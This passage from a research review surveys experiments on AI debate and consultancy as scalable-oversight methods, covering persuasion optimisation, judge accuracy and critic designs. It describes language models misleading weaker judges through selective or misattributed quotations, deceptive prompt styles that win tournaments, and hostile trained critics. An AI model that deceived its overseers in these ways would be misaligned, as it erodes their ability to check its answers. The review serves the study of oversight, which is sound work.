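In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues optimised the speakers without retraining them, mostly through *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes N versions of its argument and a program keeps the most convincing one. GPT-4-Turbo stands in for the judge. It reads each version without access to the story, next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely insists on being right, and has to name the correct answer. The program records the probability GPT-4-Turbo gives to the speaker's answer and enters only the highest-scoring version in the debate. In one printed example, two versions scored about 99.98% and 95.4%, so the program discarded the second.

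The team also tried *critique-and-refinement*. A critic model that can read the story writes several short critiques of a draft, another model picks the most helpful one, and the speaker uses it to rewrite the draft. This made speakers more persuasive than no optimisation, but best-of-N worked better. Neither method uses the answer key, and a speaker arguing for the wrong answer gets the same help as one arguing for the right answer.

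Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, even poor ones, so the team capped every transcript at 900 words. In each of three rounds, two debaters could write 150 words apiece, or a lone consultant could write 300. Before each argument, the speaker used a hidden scratchpad to list useful quotations and, from the second round of a debate, flaws in the opponent's case.

The team also tuned the speakers' instructions to increase wins rather than judge accuracy. The models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when explicitly told not to, which inflates judge accuracy.

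### From win rates to ratings

Khan and colleagues define persuasiveness through the *win rate*. For two debaters D₁ and D₂, a judge J and M questions, the win rate of D₁ is

ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) = (number of questions on which J picks D₁'s answer) / M.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters swap answers and repeat the match. A debater that wins 70% of the time with one set of answers and 40% with the other averages 55%, and any average above 50% makes it the more persuasive of the two. In an online discussion of the work, Khan worried that "persuasiveness" might be the wrong word, but thought it a reasonable name for winning regardless of which answer one has to defend.

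To compare many debaters on one scale, the team converted average win rates into *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If the debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted average win rate of D₁ is

ω̄₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 91%. The team chose the ratings that minimised the total squared difference between predicted and observed win rates. Only differences between ratings matter, so the team set the rating of unoptimised Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, to zero.

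The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters, built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 with varying amounts of optimisation. The team used the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar results, and ran 40 matches over four rounds instead of the 190 needed for every pair to meet. Each match covered 291 questions, each debated twice with the debaters' assigned answers swapped. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of optimisation. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 won 18% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, whereas GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 were almost evenly matched.

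To find out whether the truth has an advantage, the team then used the answer key to give every debater two further ratings, Eᶜ for defending correct answers and Eᴵ for defending incorrect ones. When D₁ defends only correct answers, its win rate is

ω_C(D₁, D₂, J) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400)).

Suppose two copies of the same debater argue against each other, and the debater's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the correct answer. The judge then picks the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%. That probability would be 50% with no advantage and about 76% with a 200-point advantage.

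Elo ratings require opponents, which consultancy does not have. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) generalises the idea with an *expected agent score*. With wrong and right assignments equally likely, it is

expected agent score = ½ log(p_true) + ½ log(p_false),

where the two probabilities are those in the agent score difference described earlier. With values of 0.9 and 0.4 and natural logarithms, the score is about −0.51, and a speaker that always convinces the judge completely scores zero. Researchers can then check whether the reward for telling the truth grows or shrinks as this score rises.

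### Opposite effects in debate and consultancy

In the tournament, debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, with GPT-4-Turbo judging. The higher a debater's overall rating, the more often the judge picked the correct answer. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate.

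Optimisation can make a debater better at defending wrong answers and still make judges more accurate, if it improves the defence of correct answers more. In an invented example, a debater starts with a rating of 50 when defending correct answers and −50 when defending incorrect ones. When two of its copies debate each other, the judge is right 64% of the time, as calculated above. Optimisation then raises the first rating by 150 points, to 200, and the second by 100 points, to 50. The gap between the copies grows from 100 points to 150, and the judge is right about 70% of the time.

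A wrong consultant also gets better with optimisation but never faces an improved opponent. Let c be the share of correct consultants whom the judge believes and w the share of wrong ones. The consultants' win rate, which measures their persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy are then

win rate W = (c + w) / 2,

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2 = ½ + c − W.

If a judge already believes 90% of correct consultants, that share (c) can rise by only ten points. Once it stops rising, each further one-point increase in win rate lowers the judge's accuracy by one point, until accuracy reaches 50% when the consultant always wins. Part of the decline in accuracy is therefore arithmetic. Debate ratings have no built-in link to accuracy, because one debater's win is always the other's loss.

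As the number of sampled arguments increased, consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at supporting correct answers and poor at supporting wrong ones, which left more room for improvement on wrong answers. Sampling many arguments also gave the models more chances to find deceptive approaches.

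### Accuracy and confidence

The team also tested whether people would respond in the same way as model judges. It recruited 30 people, paid them $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions with feedback. It then kept 21, based on how closely their verdicts matched the group's and how well they explained them. It deliberately ignored whether the verdicts were correct, because someone supervising a model on questions beyond human knowledge could not check that either. The final test produced 953 human verdicts on 47 questions, using best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo speakers.

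| Judge | Without arguments | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the stories. Debate therefore closed roughly 60% of the gap between judging without arguments and judging with the full text, while consultancy closed about 13%. The team expected people with the text to be right at least 89% of the time, based on how earlier readers did on the hard QuALITY questions. The accuracy figure for people judging without arguments comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is slightly less comparable than the other two.

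Human judges' accuracy in debate was ten points higher than with GPT-4 in 2023, while their accuracy in consultancy had barely changed. Better debating by the models is a plausible explanation, although the questions and judges were also different. Julian Michael, who had worked on the earlier experiments, told Quanta Magazine that the models had become "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

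Letting human judges ask their own questions made little difference. In the *static* version of each set-up, they read a finished transcript, and GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. In the *interactive* version, they asked the questions themselves. Human accuracy in debate was the same in both versions. Debate beat consultancy in the static version (p = 0.001) and in the interactive one, though the evidence there was weaker (p = 0.048).

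Human judges stated a probability between 5% and 95% for each answer and could not choose 50%. In static debates, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold. People judging debates were somewhat underconfident, unlike the judges of 2023, who were overconfident. The judges had played a calibration game for one to two hours beforehand, which may have contributed to this. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge, especially in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate.

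Combining the verdicts of several human judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different transcript of a debate on the same question, so the improvement could come from cancelling out judges' mistakes or debates in which the honest speaker happened to argue poorly. Having GPT-4-Turbo judge transcripts repeatedly and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. A majority vote cannot correct an error if the same misleading transcript leads the model to it nearly every time.

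### How the wrong side won

Human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each mistake, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. They often found more than one cause, so the percentages below overlap.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the wrong consultant | 74% | – |
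| Judge believed the wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Speaker for the correct answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| Speaker for the correct answer barely responded to the opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly demonstrate the correct answer | 5% | 26% |

Consultants arguing for a wrong answer succeeded mainly by quoting selectively. Their quotations were usually genuine and seemed to fit their answer, but they left out passages that contradicted it. In one session, the question was why nobody in a small town had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. He was a visitor from another star system, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted a post office worker and the police, who did not know him, though these quotations fit either answer.

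The judge sensibly asked whether the man could be using an alias because he came from space, and whether there was any evidence that the name was false. The consultant answered with more of the same quotations and never mentioned a passage in which one of the travellers describes centuries of visits to other star systems. The judge settled on the false name with 55% confidence. An honest consultant would also have produced no evidence against its answer, because none would have existed, so a judge who cannot see the story has no reliable way to distinguish the two cases.

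The consultants' instructions encouraged this behaviour. They recommended choosing quotations that supported the assigned answer more than the other one, and described winning, "not absolute honesty", as the main objective. The instructions for interactive debate contained the same advice, but those for static debate did not. Human judges were equally accurate in both kinds of debate, so the missing advice probably did not give static debate an unfair advantage.

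In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but often it didn't. One question asked what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both aliens, but Paul is looking for human meat, while the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater arguing for the wrong answer quoted the line about tourists and attributed it to Paul. The other debater correctly objected, but repeated the same quotation about meat in all three rounds. It could have shown who said what by quoting Paul's complaint that the plan for tourists could spoil a lot of good meat. The judge again chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, so a 75% confidence threshold would have removed both mistakes.

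The lie was about who had spoken the words about tourists. The program that checked quotations correctly confirmed the words but could not confirm the speaker.

To find out how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and removed either the arguments or the quotations. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. In the 2022 experiments, too, quotations had helped readers and the arguments around them had not. Of 16 human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The team kept the arguments because transcripts with them are easier to read and closer to how people use language models.

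Labels that mark a quotation as genuine also help only if the judge uses them. Under the team's early instructions, relabelling one side's genuine quotations as unverified had little effect on GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy. The model discounted the relabelled quotations only after the team made the instructions stricter.

### Would stronger models give the same result?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested only one kind of question, about short science fiction stories, so its title is more general than its evidence. Extending the result to models that surpass their judges requires several assumptions, and the most doubtful concerns evidence. More persuasive debaters used more genuine quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters made up quotations more often. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore partly meant selecting for good evidence, and a story usually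 contains more evidence for the correct answer than for the wrong one. If nobody can check a debater's evidence, selecting for persuasiveness might favour convincing inventions. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to depend on evidence that judges can verify.

It is also unclear how much refutation helped judges, although the 2018 argument for debate depends on it. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and more rounds made weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate. Debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, so a one-round debate contains no replies. At least for model judges, much of the benefit may come from seeing quotations chosen by both sides.

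The judge could not read the story but was otherwise about as capable as the speakers, at least when GPT-4-Turbo filled both roles. Khan and colleagues also tried debates without a hidden text, using standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and found that GPT-4 speakers mostly failed to help their judges. Later work, including that of Kenton and colleagues, looks more closely at judges who can see the evidence.

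Optimisation by sampling is also limited in what it can find. If a model would use some deceptive trick in one argument out of 10,000, the trick would come up for selection under best-of-16 in only about one turn in 600. Reinforcement learning could reward the trick whenever it worked, and so make it common. Khan disagreed with such worries and called best-of-N a really good approximation of what reinforcement learning does. The team's data are not enough to settle this. GPT-4-Turbo's rating stopped improving beyond best-of-16, possibly because the team had made the sampling more random for best-of-32. The only training the team tried was fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates between people, which helped modestly. Properly testing the effect of training models to persuade took separate experiments, although Quanta Magazine described the speakers in this one as having been trained that way.

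The correct side's advantage might have come from the models' habits rather than from the truth. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models are more persuasive when they defend positions that match their prior beliefs. GPT-4-Turbo could answer almost all of the story questions when it had the text, so it nearly always believed the correct answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF makes models inclined towards honesty and that debate might not work with deceptive models. They had no access to models trained only to be helpful, which might have lied more readily.

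Optimisation widened the gap between the two sides in debate, which counts against reluctance as the whole explanation. Best-of-N discards half-hearted arguments, and it had more room to improve arguments on the wrong side, where the persuasiveness of GPT-4-Turbo's drafts varied more. If reluctance fully explained the gap, optimisation should have narrowed it.

The evidence that persuasiveness helps judges is weaker for human judges than for model judges. The team collected another 519 human judgments with two less persuasive speakers, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). The best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141. People were less accurate after debates between the less persuasive speakers, as the theory predicts. But they did about equally well with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, despite the 139-point gap. The ratings came from model judges, and people apparently find different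 things persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo was also better at reading comprehension than the other two, so its advantage with human judges may not have come from persuasiveness alone.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with another form of optimisation on the same kind of question. They wrote 35 short instructions for debaters in seven styles, such as logic, flattery and deception. Over 20 generations, they held tournaments between Qwen 2.5 models following these instructions, discarded the less successful half of each style and had a model write variations on the rest. In one run, instructions with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892. That run used only ten questions, and the inclusion of one deliberately inept style probably strengthened the correlation.

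Reedi and colleagues also optimised instructions directly for judge accuracy. In most comparisons, the instructions optimised for persuasion lost less accuracy on new questions than these did. But in a run with 100 questions, the deceptive style, which had started from instructions such as "You invent data" and "You lie", overtook the logical one in the last two generations. They conclude that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone, because this can reward deception.

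Experiments on other kinds of question had mixed results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models try to persuade people of right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The models had no opponent, and there was no hidden text. Arguing for the truth gave them only a small advantage, and only with people who had been very confident in their own answers. This is consistent with the weak results for consultancy, but it also means that a capable model does not by itself make the truth easier to defend. Carro and colleagues tested the far more capable Claude Opus 4.5, also without a hidden text, both with an opponent (debate) and without one (consultancy). Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy. They did not vary how persuasive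 the speaker was, so their result supports ranking debate above consultancy but not the claim that more persuasive speakers make judges more accurate.

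## Judges who can see the evidence, and models that choose their own side

Experiments that hide the story from the judge don't show whether debate protects the judge from wrong arguments or mainly passes on the hidden information. To find out, researchers have to show the judge everything and give the speakers another advantage, such as greater skill. Results for debate have been much weaker in these experiments, with some exceptions in 2026.

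### Nine kinds of question, most with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first broad test. They drew 128 questions from each of nine sets and paired each correct answer with a randomly picked wrong one. In three sets, the speakers can read a text that the judge can't see. These are QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA (very hard science questions) that includes an expert's explanation. In five other sets, the judge sees everything the speakers see. These consist of questions on school and college subjects, questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, math word problems, logic puzzles, and GPQA without the explanation. The ninth set adds images, which the judge also sees.

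Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in all the main experiments, over three rounds and with best-of-4 sampling. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models are now several generations old.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Whether it beat a judge answering alone depended on the judge and on whether there was a hidden text:

| Judge | Debate compared with judging alone, text hidden | Debate compared with judging alone, nothing hidden |
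|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and debate made no significant difference on them. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the speakers. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained little or nothing from debate when they could see the evidence. A single p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is weak support for a benefit.

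Debate was also a poor substitute for the hidden text. Every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it read the article itself.

The team examined 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had picked the wrong answer despite seeing all the evidence. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made its own logical error. The speaker for the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use the correction. A correct refutation was often not enough to win, although the 2018 case for debate assumes that a refuted lie loses. The 12 mistakes on questions about common falsehoods were more varied. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest speaker chose a reading that suited its answer. In two others, the dishonest speaker drew the judge's attention to only part of the question.

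Neither reducing the debate from three rounds to one nor letting the second speaker see the first one's latest argument had a significant effect. When asking judges to reason step by step before deciding had any effect, it tended to make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the speakers' better reasoning. They also suggest that these models were trained to answer questions directly, so judging a debate was unfamiliar, and that some training as judges might help.

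When a text was hidden from judges, more persuasive speakers still made them more accurate, as Khan and colleagues had found. When nothing was hidden, the speakers differed less in persuasiveness and judge accuracy changed less. The correct answer was generally easier to defend, but on these tasks that advantage was not clearly larger for more persuasive speakers.

### Letting the consultant choose

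Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline because it makes the model argue for the wrong answer half of the time. In March 2024, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a stronger one in *Open consultancy*. The model chooses which answer to defend, and its reward is the probability that the judge assigns to that answer. After training, the developer uses the model's chosen answer without consulting the judge.

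Let c_true and c_false be how convincing the judge finds the best argument for the correct answer and for the wrong one. A model that knows both values and wants the reward will choose the more convincing side, so it answers correctly whenever

c_true > c_false.

Roger argues that this works even on a model that would prefer to deceive, because training penalises it for choosing the less convincing side.

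Open consultancy might even beat debate if judges are erratic. For example, a judge might rate arguments for correct answers at 60 out of 100 on average and arguments for wrong answers at 50, but any single rating could be off by 40 points in either direction. In a debate, the judge compares two such ratings once and often picks the wrong side. A consultant in training receives thousands of ratings, learns that correct answers score ten points higher on average, and so always argues for the answer it thinks is correct. It can also work through a problem before choosing a side. A speaker with an assigned answer has less reason to do this, because honest reasoning would lead to the other answer half the time.

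Khan disagreed with Roger, arguing that how convincing an argument is depends on the set-up. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either one if shown it alone, but in a debate the judge has to compare them. Khan saw no reason to expect truth to be more convincing in consultancy, where non-expert judges have great difficulty telling truth from lies.

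This matters most if the model is actively trying to mislead. When the wrong answer is easier to defend, a deceptive model that chooses its own side can defend it every time, while one with assigned sides can do so only half the time. Roger replies that a developer who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of consulting the model. But that is hard to know for the questions that call for an expert. Roger accepted that debate would probably work better with very capable models, because the interaction between arguments often matters.

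A researcher who had used the even split in earlier experiments defended it as a measurement tool, because it prevents a judge from scoring well simply by agreeing and makes it easier to see how much information each set-up provides. Debaters could also choose their own answers, so the fair comparison for open consultancy would be an equally open form of debate. Roger agreed that the even split made sense for measurement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) nevertheless uses open consultancy in its human experiments.

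Kenton and colleagues tried both open versions by reusing their transcripts. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. The model's direct answers were correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images. In *open debate*, one speaker defends the answer it would have chosen and the other has to oppose that answer.

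In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones. Overall, they were no more accurate than in open consultancy, and they were less accurate on questions with a hidden text.

Hypothetical acceptance rates can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. If a judge in open consultancy accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, accuracy is 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 10% = 77.2%. If a judge in open debate accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy is 0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 60% = 76.8%. The two accuracies are almost equal, but the false positive rate falls from 90% to 40%.

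The accuracy figures first reported for open consultancy were too low. Roger pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant, and Kenton and colleagues then found a mistake in how they had selected the transcripts. They published corrected results in July 2024. Roger also observed that the experiment did not answer his main question. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for what it believed, so its wrong answers were honest mistakes. Nobody had trained it to be convincing and then checked whether it still chose the correct answer.

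### When both answers are wrong

If researchers assign one correct and one wrong answer, the judge knows that one speaker is right. But models that write their own answers can both be wrong, so a useful judge has to be able to reject both. Elasky and Nakasako tested this second setup in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026). Two proposers each write a solution and then argue over two rounds. The judge may then accept both solutions, one or neither.

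The researchers paired GPT-5-mini with a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. The tasks were programming problems, whose solutions can be checked with software tests, and ARC-AGI visual reasoning puzzles. For comparison, they used a double consultancy, in which each proposer defends its solution without responding to the other, and a version in which the judge sees the solutions but no speeches.

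On the programming problems, GPT-5-nano accepted 30% of wrong solutions without any speeches, 39% after a double consultancy and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, it judged correctly 62% of the time after a consultancy and 11% after a debate.

Elasky and Nakasako think the exchange itself misled the judge, which saw two confident speakers answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Consultancy involved no such exchange, and the judge remained more sceptical. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave without speeches, while debate changed 21%. Of the changes caused by debate, 76% were for the worse, so debate made about 16 verdicts in every 100 worse.

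Overall accuracy partly hides this, because both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82% of the programming rounds. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key. The original set of 1,140 programming problems included 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. The researchers used a repaired version, but in later work they abandoned the dataset because its labels were unreliable. But faulty labels would affect every set-up and are unlikely to explain a jump from 30% to 90%.

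The proposers also had little reason to expose each other's errors. Elasky and colleagues explained in June 2026 that they had dropped debates between two proposers because debaters lack an incentive to engage with each other when the judge grades each solution separately. A proposer whose own code is wrong gains nothing by finding a bug in its rival's code. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, only one speaker can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The February result is therefore a warning about how a weak judge reacts to the appearance of a debate, and is weaker evidence about that competitive game.

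Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy under 16 conditions, half of them with a single proposer and a critic. Debate did worse in 11, equally well in four and better in one. It did better with a single GPT-5-mini proposer on ARC-AGI and best-of-4 sampling of the speeches. Selection raised accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Debate's false positive rate fell by 14.7 points. On the programming problems with a single proposer, selection slightly favoured consultancy.

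### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported better results with a proposer and a critic. The critic reads the proposer's solution and decides whether to agree, then both give speeches. The judge, who can see the problem, the solution and the speeches, decides whether the solution is correct. Neither model has to defend something it thinks is false. The main comparison is with open consultancy, which has no critic.

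The researchers measured the judge with *macro-F1*, which limits how well a judge can score by approving nearly everything. For the correct solutions,

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, b the number of wrong solutions it accepts and c the number of correct solutions it rejects. The same calculation for the wrong solutions starts from the number that the judge rightly rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results.

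If a judge reviews 60 correct and 40 wrong solutions and accepts them all, the accuracy is 60%. The F1 scores are 120/160 = 0.75 for the correct solutions and 0 for the wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.375. A judge who accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 16 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 78%, F1 scores of about 0.83 and 0.69, and a macro-F1 of about 0.76.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a weaker judge with a stronger speaker that played both proposer and critic. The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, and the puzzles were the 120 in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The last two columns give the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself.

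| Speaker and judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
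| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. The gain for the large Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because consultancy improved. They consider 7.3 the more reliable figure. Debate had no detectable effect in the other two pairings, and the data are precise enough that a gain of more than about three to five points is unlikely there.

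Where debate helped, it cut the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions. In consultancy, judges heard only the proposer, which made them more inclined to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. In debate, the critic gave them something concrete to check, such as an input on which the code fails or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule.

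The critic made some judges stricter, but it made Opus 4.5, which had been too suspicious, more lenient. The researchers compared judges who saw only the solution with judges who also saw the critic's opening assessment. With the assessment, the larger Qwen judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions was 35 percentage points lower, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 20.5 points lower. Opus 4.5 accepted 33.3 points more of the correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

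Almost all of the benefit came from this opening assessment. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant to defend a separate solution did not help either. Macro-F1 did not change significantly in the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the smaller one. More text from the stronger model was apparently not enough to help judges without an independent assessment.

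### When a critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

The critic's advantage is the difference between its macro-F1 and that of a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, this difference was close to zero, so the judge had little to gain from adopting the critic's view. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. These models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly assessed 76% to 91% of the solutions. Because this was also true in the pairings where debate had no effect, being better at checking isn't enough to make debate work.

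A stronger judge should then need the critic less. The researchers tested this by giving the same transcripts from the large Qwen pairing to a judge as strong as the speakers. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.83 in debate, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This is better evidence than a comparison between pairings because only the judge changed.

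The evidence about checking is less clear. The gpt-oss judge worked through the solution in 82% of the reviewed consultancy verdicts but in only 31% of the debate verdicts, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The successful judges worked through the solution themselves in nearly every case, but each one's macro-F1 also ended up within three points of its critic's, as would be expected if it had copied the critic.

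Elasky and colleagues later found that the large Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to fail on harder problems, which explains part of the drop. Even so, the researchers concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution for itself. The same judge had shown its own working in 98% of the reviewed verdicts, so a judge can evidently write out a check and still reach the critic's conclusion. The review also covered only correct verdicts, so it cannot show how carefully judges checked when they were misled.

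Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the comparison can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the result. Every critic came from the same model family as its judge, or at least the same developer, so critics and judges may have shared blind spots.

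In June 2026, the researchers added three pairings on competition mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, so it has now succeeded in five of eight pairings. One of the new successes was gpt-oss, which had shown no benefit on code. But its macro-F1 was 0.682 after a consultancy, 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution, so debate avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy but didn't help the judge more than the solution alone. The three original successes are stronger evidence for debate, because debate also beat showing the solution alone, by 15 to 19 points.

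### Cooperative critics and hostile ones

Julian Michael told Elasky and colleagues that their design sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and not like adversarial debate. He argued that researchers working on scalable oversight need to test the dangerous, adversarial case, in which a model tries to win acceptance for a solution it has identified as wrong, or a critic tries to win regardless of the truth. An honest critic that is better than the judge will of course improve the verdicts.

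Michael also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, because judges in consultancy say yes more often, and a judge who guesses at random scores lower on macro-F1 if it nearly always says yes than if it divides its guesses evenly. Elasky and colleagues answered that, for the large Qwen pairing on code, random guessing at the observed rates would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 points they had measured. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original successes. They accepted that their critic was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of debate.

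*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more cooperative format. Two models start with different answers to an expert-level question, one of them correct. In each turn they look for exactly where they disagree, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge, who sees everything, was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which the models could not change sides.

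Their analysis assumes that a judge almost always accepts an answer on which the models agree. This gives

judge accuracy ≈ P(both models end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q,

where q is the probability that the judge picks the correct side of a remaining disagreement. In an invented case, the models agree on the truth half of the time, agree on the wrong answer 30% of the time and otherwise still disagree. If the judge then guesses, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60%. In the 30% of cases that Jiang and colleagues call the "agreement trap", the judge accepts a wrong answer and no speaker is left to object. They assume that both models reason honestly, and concede that dishonest models would make their method about as vulnerable as debate.

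Training can also make a critic hostile. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (July 2026), a critic rewarded for persuading the judge learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and a weak judge increasingly rejected those solutions. The May experiments did not train critics this way, so their false positive rates show how a critic can help a judge before it has any reason to exploit the judge.

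### Why the February and May results differ

The worst February result came from two proposers, while the May experiments used one proposer and a critic, which assesses the solution rather than defending its own. This difference can't be the whole explanation. Debate did worse in six of the eight February comparisons with two proposers and made no difference in the other two, but it apparently also did worse in five of the eight with a single proposer and a critic.

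The choice of judges probably mattered as much. The February experiments used two small models as judges, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B judged again in May with a stronger partner and again gained nothing from debate. Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-35B did benefit. On this reading, the May results are consistent with February's and add that a good critic helps more capable judges.

The tasks and measurements changed as well. GPT-5-mini had already solved most of the February programming problems, which left little for a critic to find. In May, the researchers chose harder problems with more reliable answer keys and replaced accuracy with macro-F1. By June they had tried and discarded several other datasets, some because the models solved nearly everything and some because the labels were poor. These were good reasons to change the set-up, but the researchers still found the successful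 version by searching.

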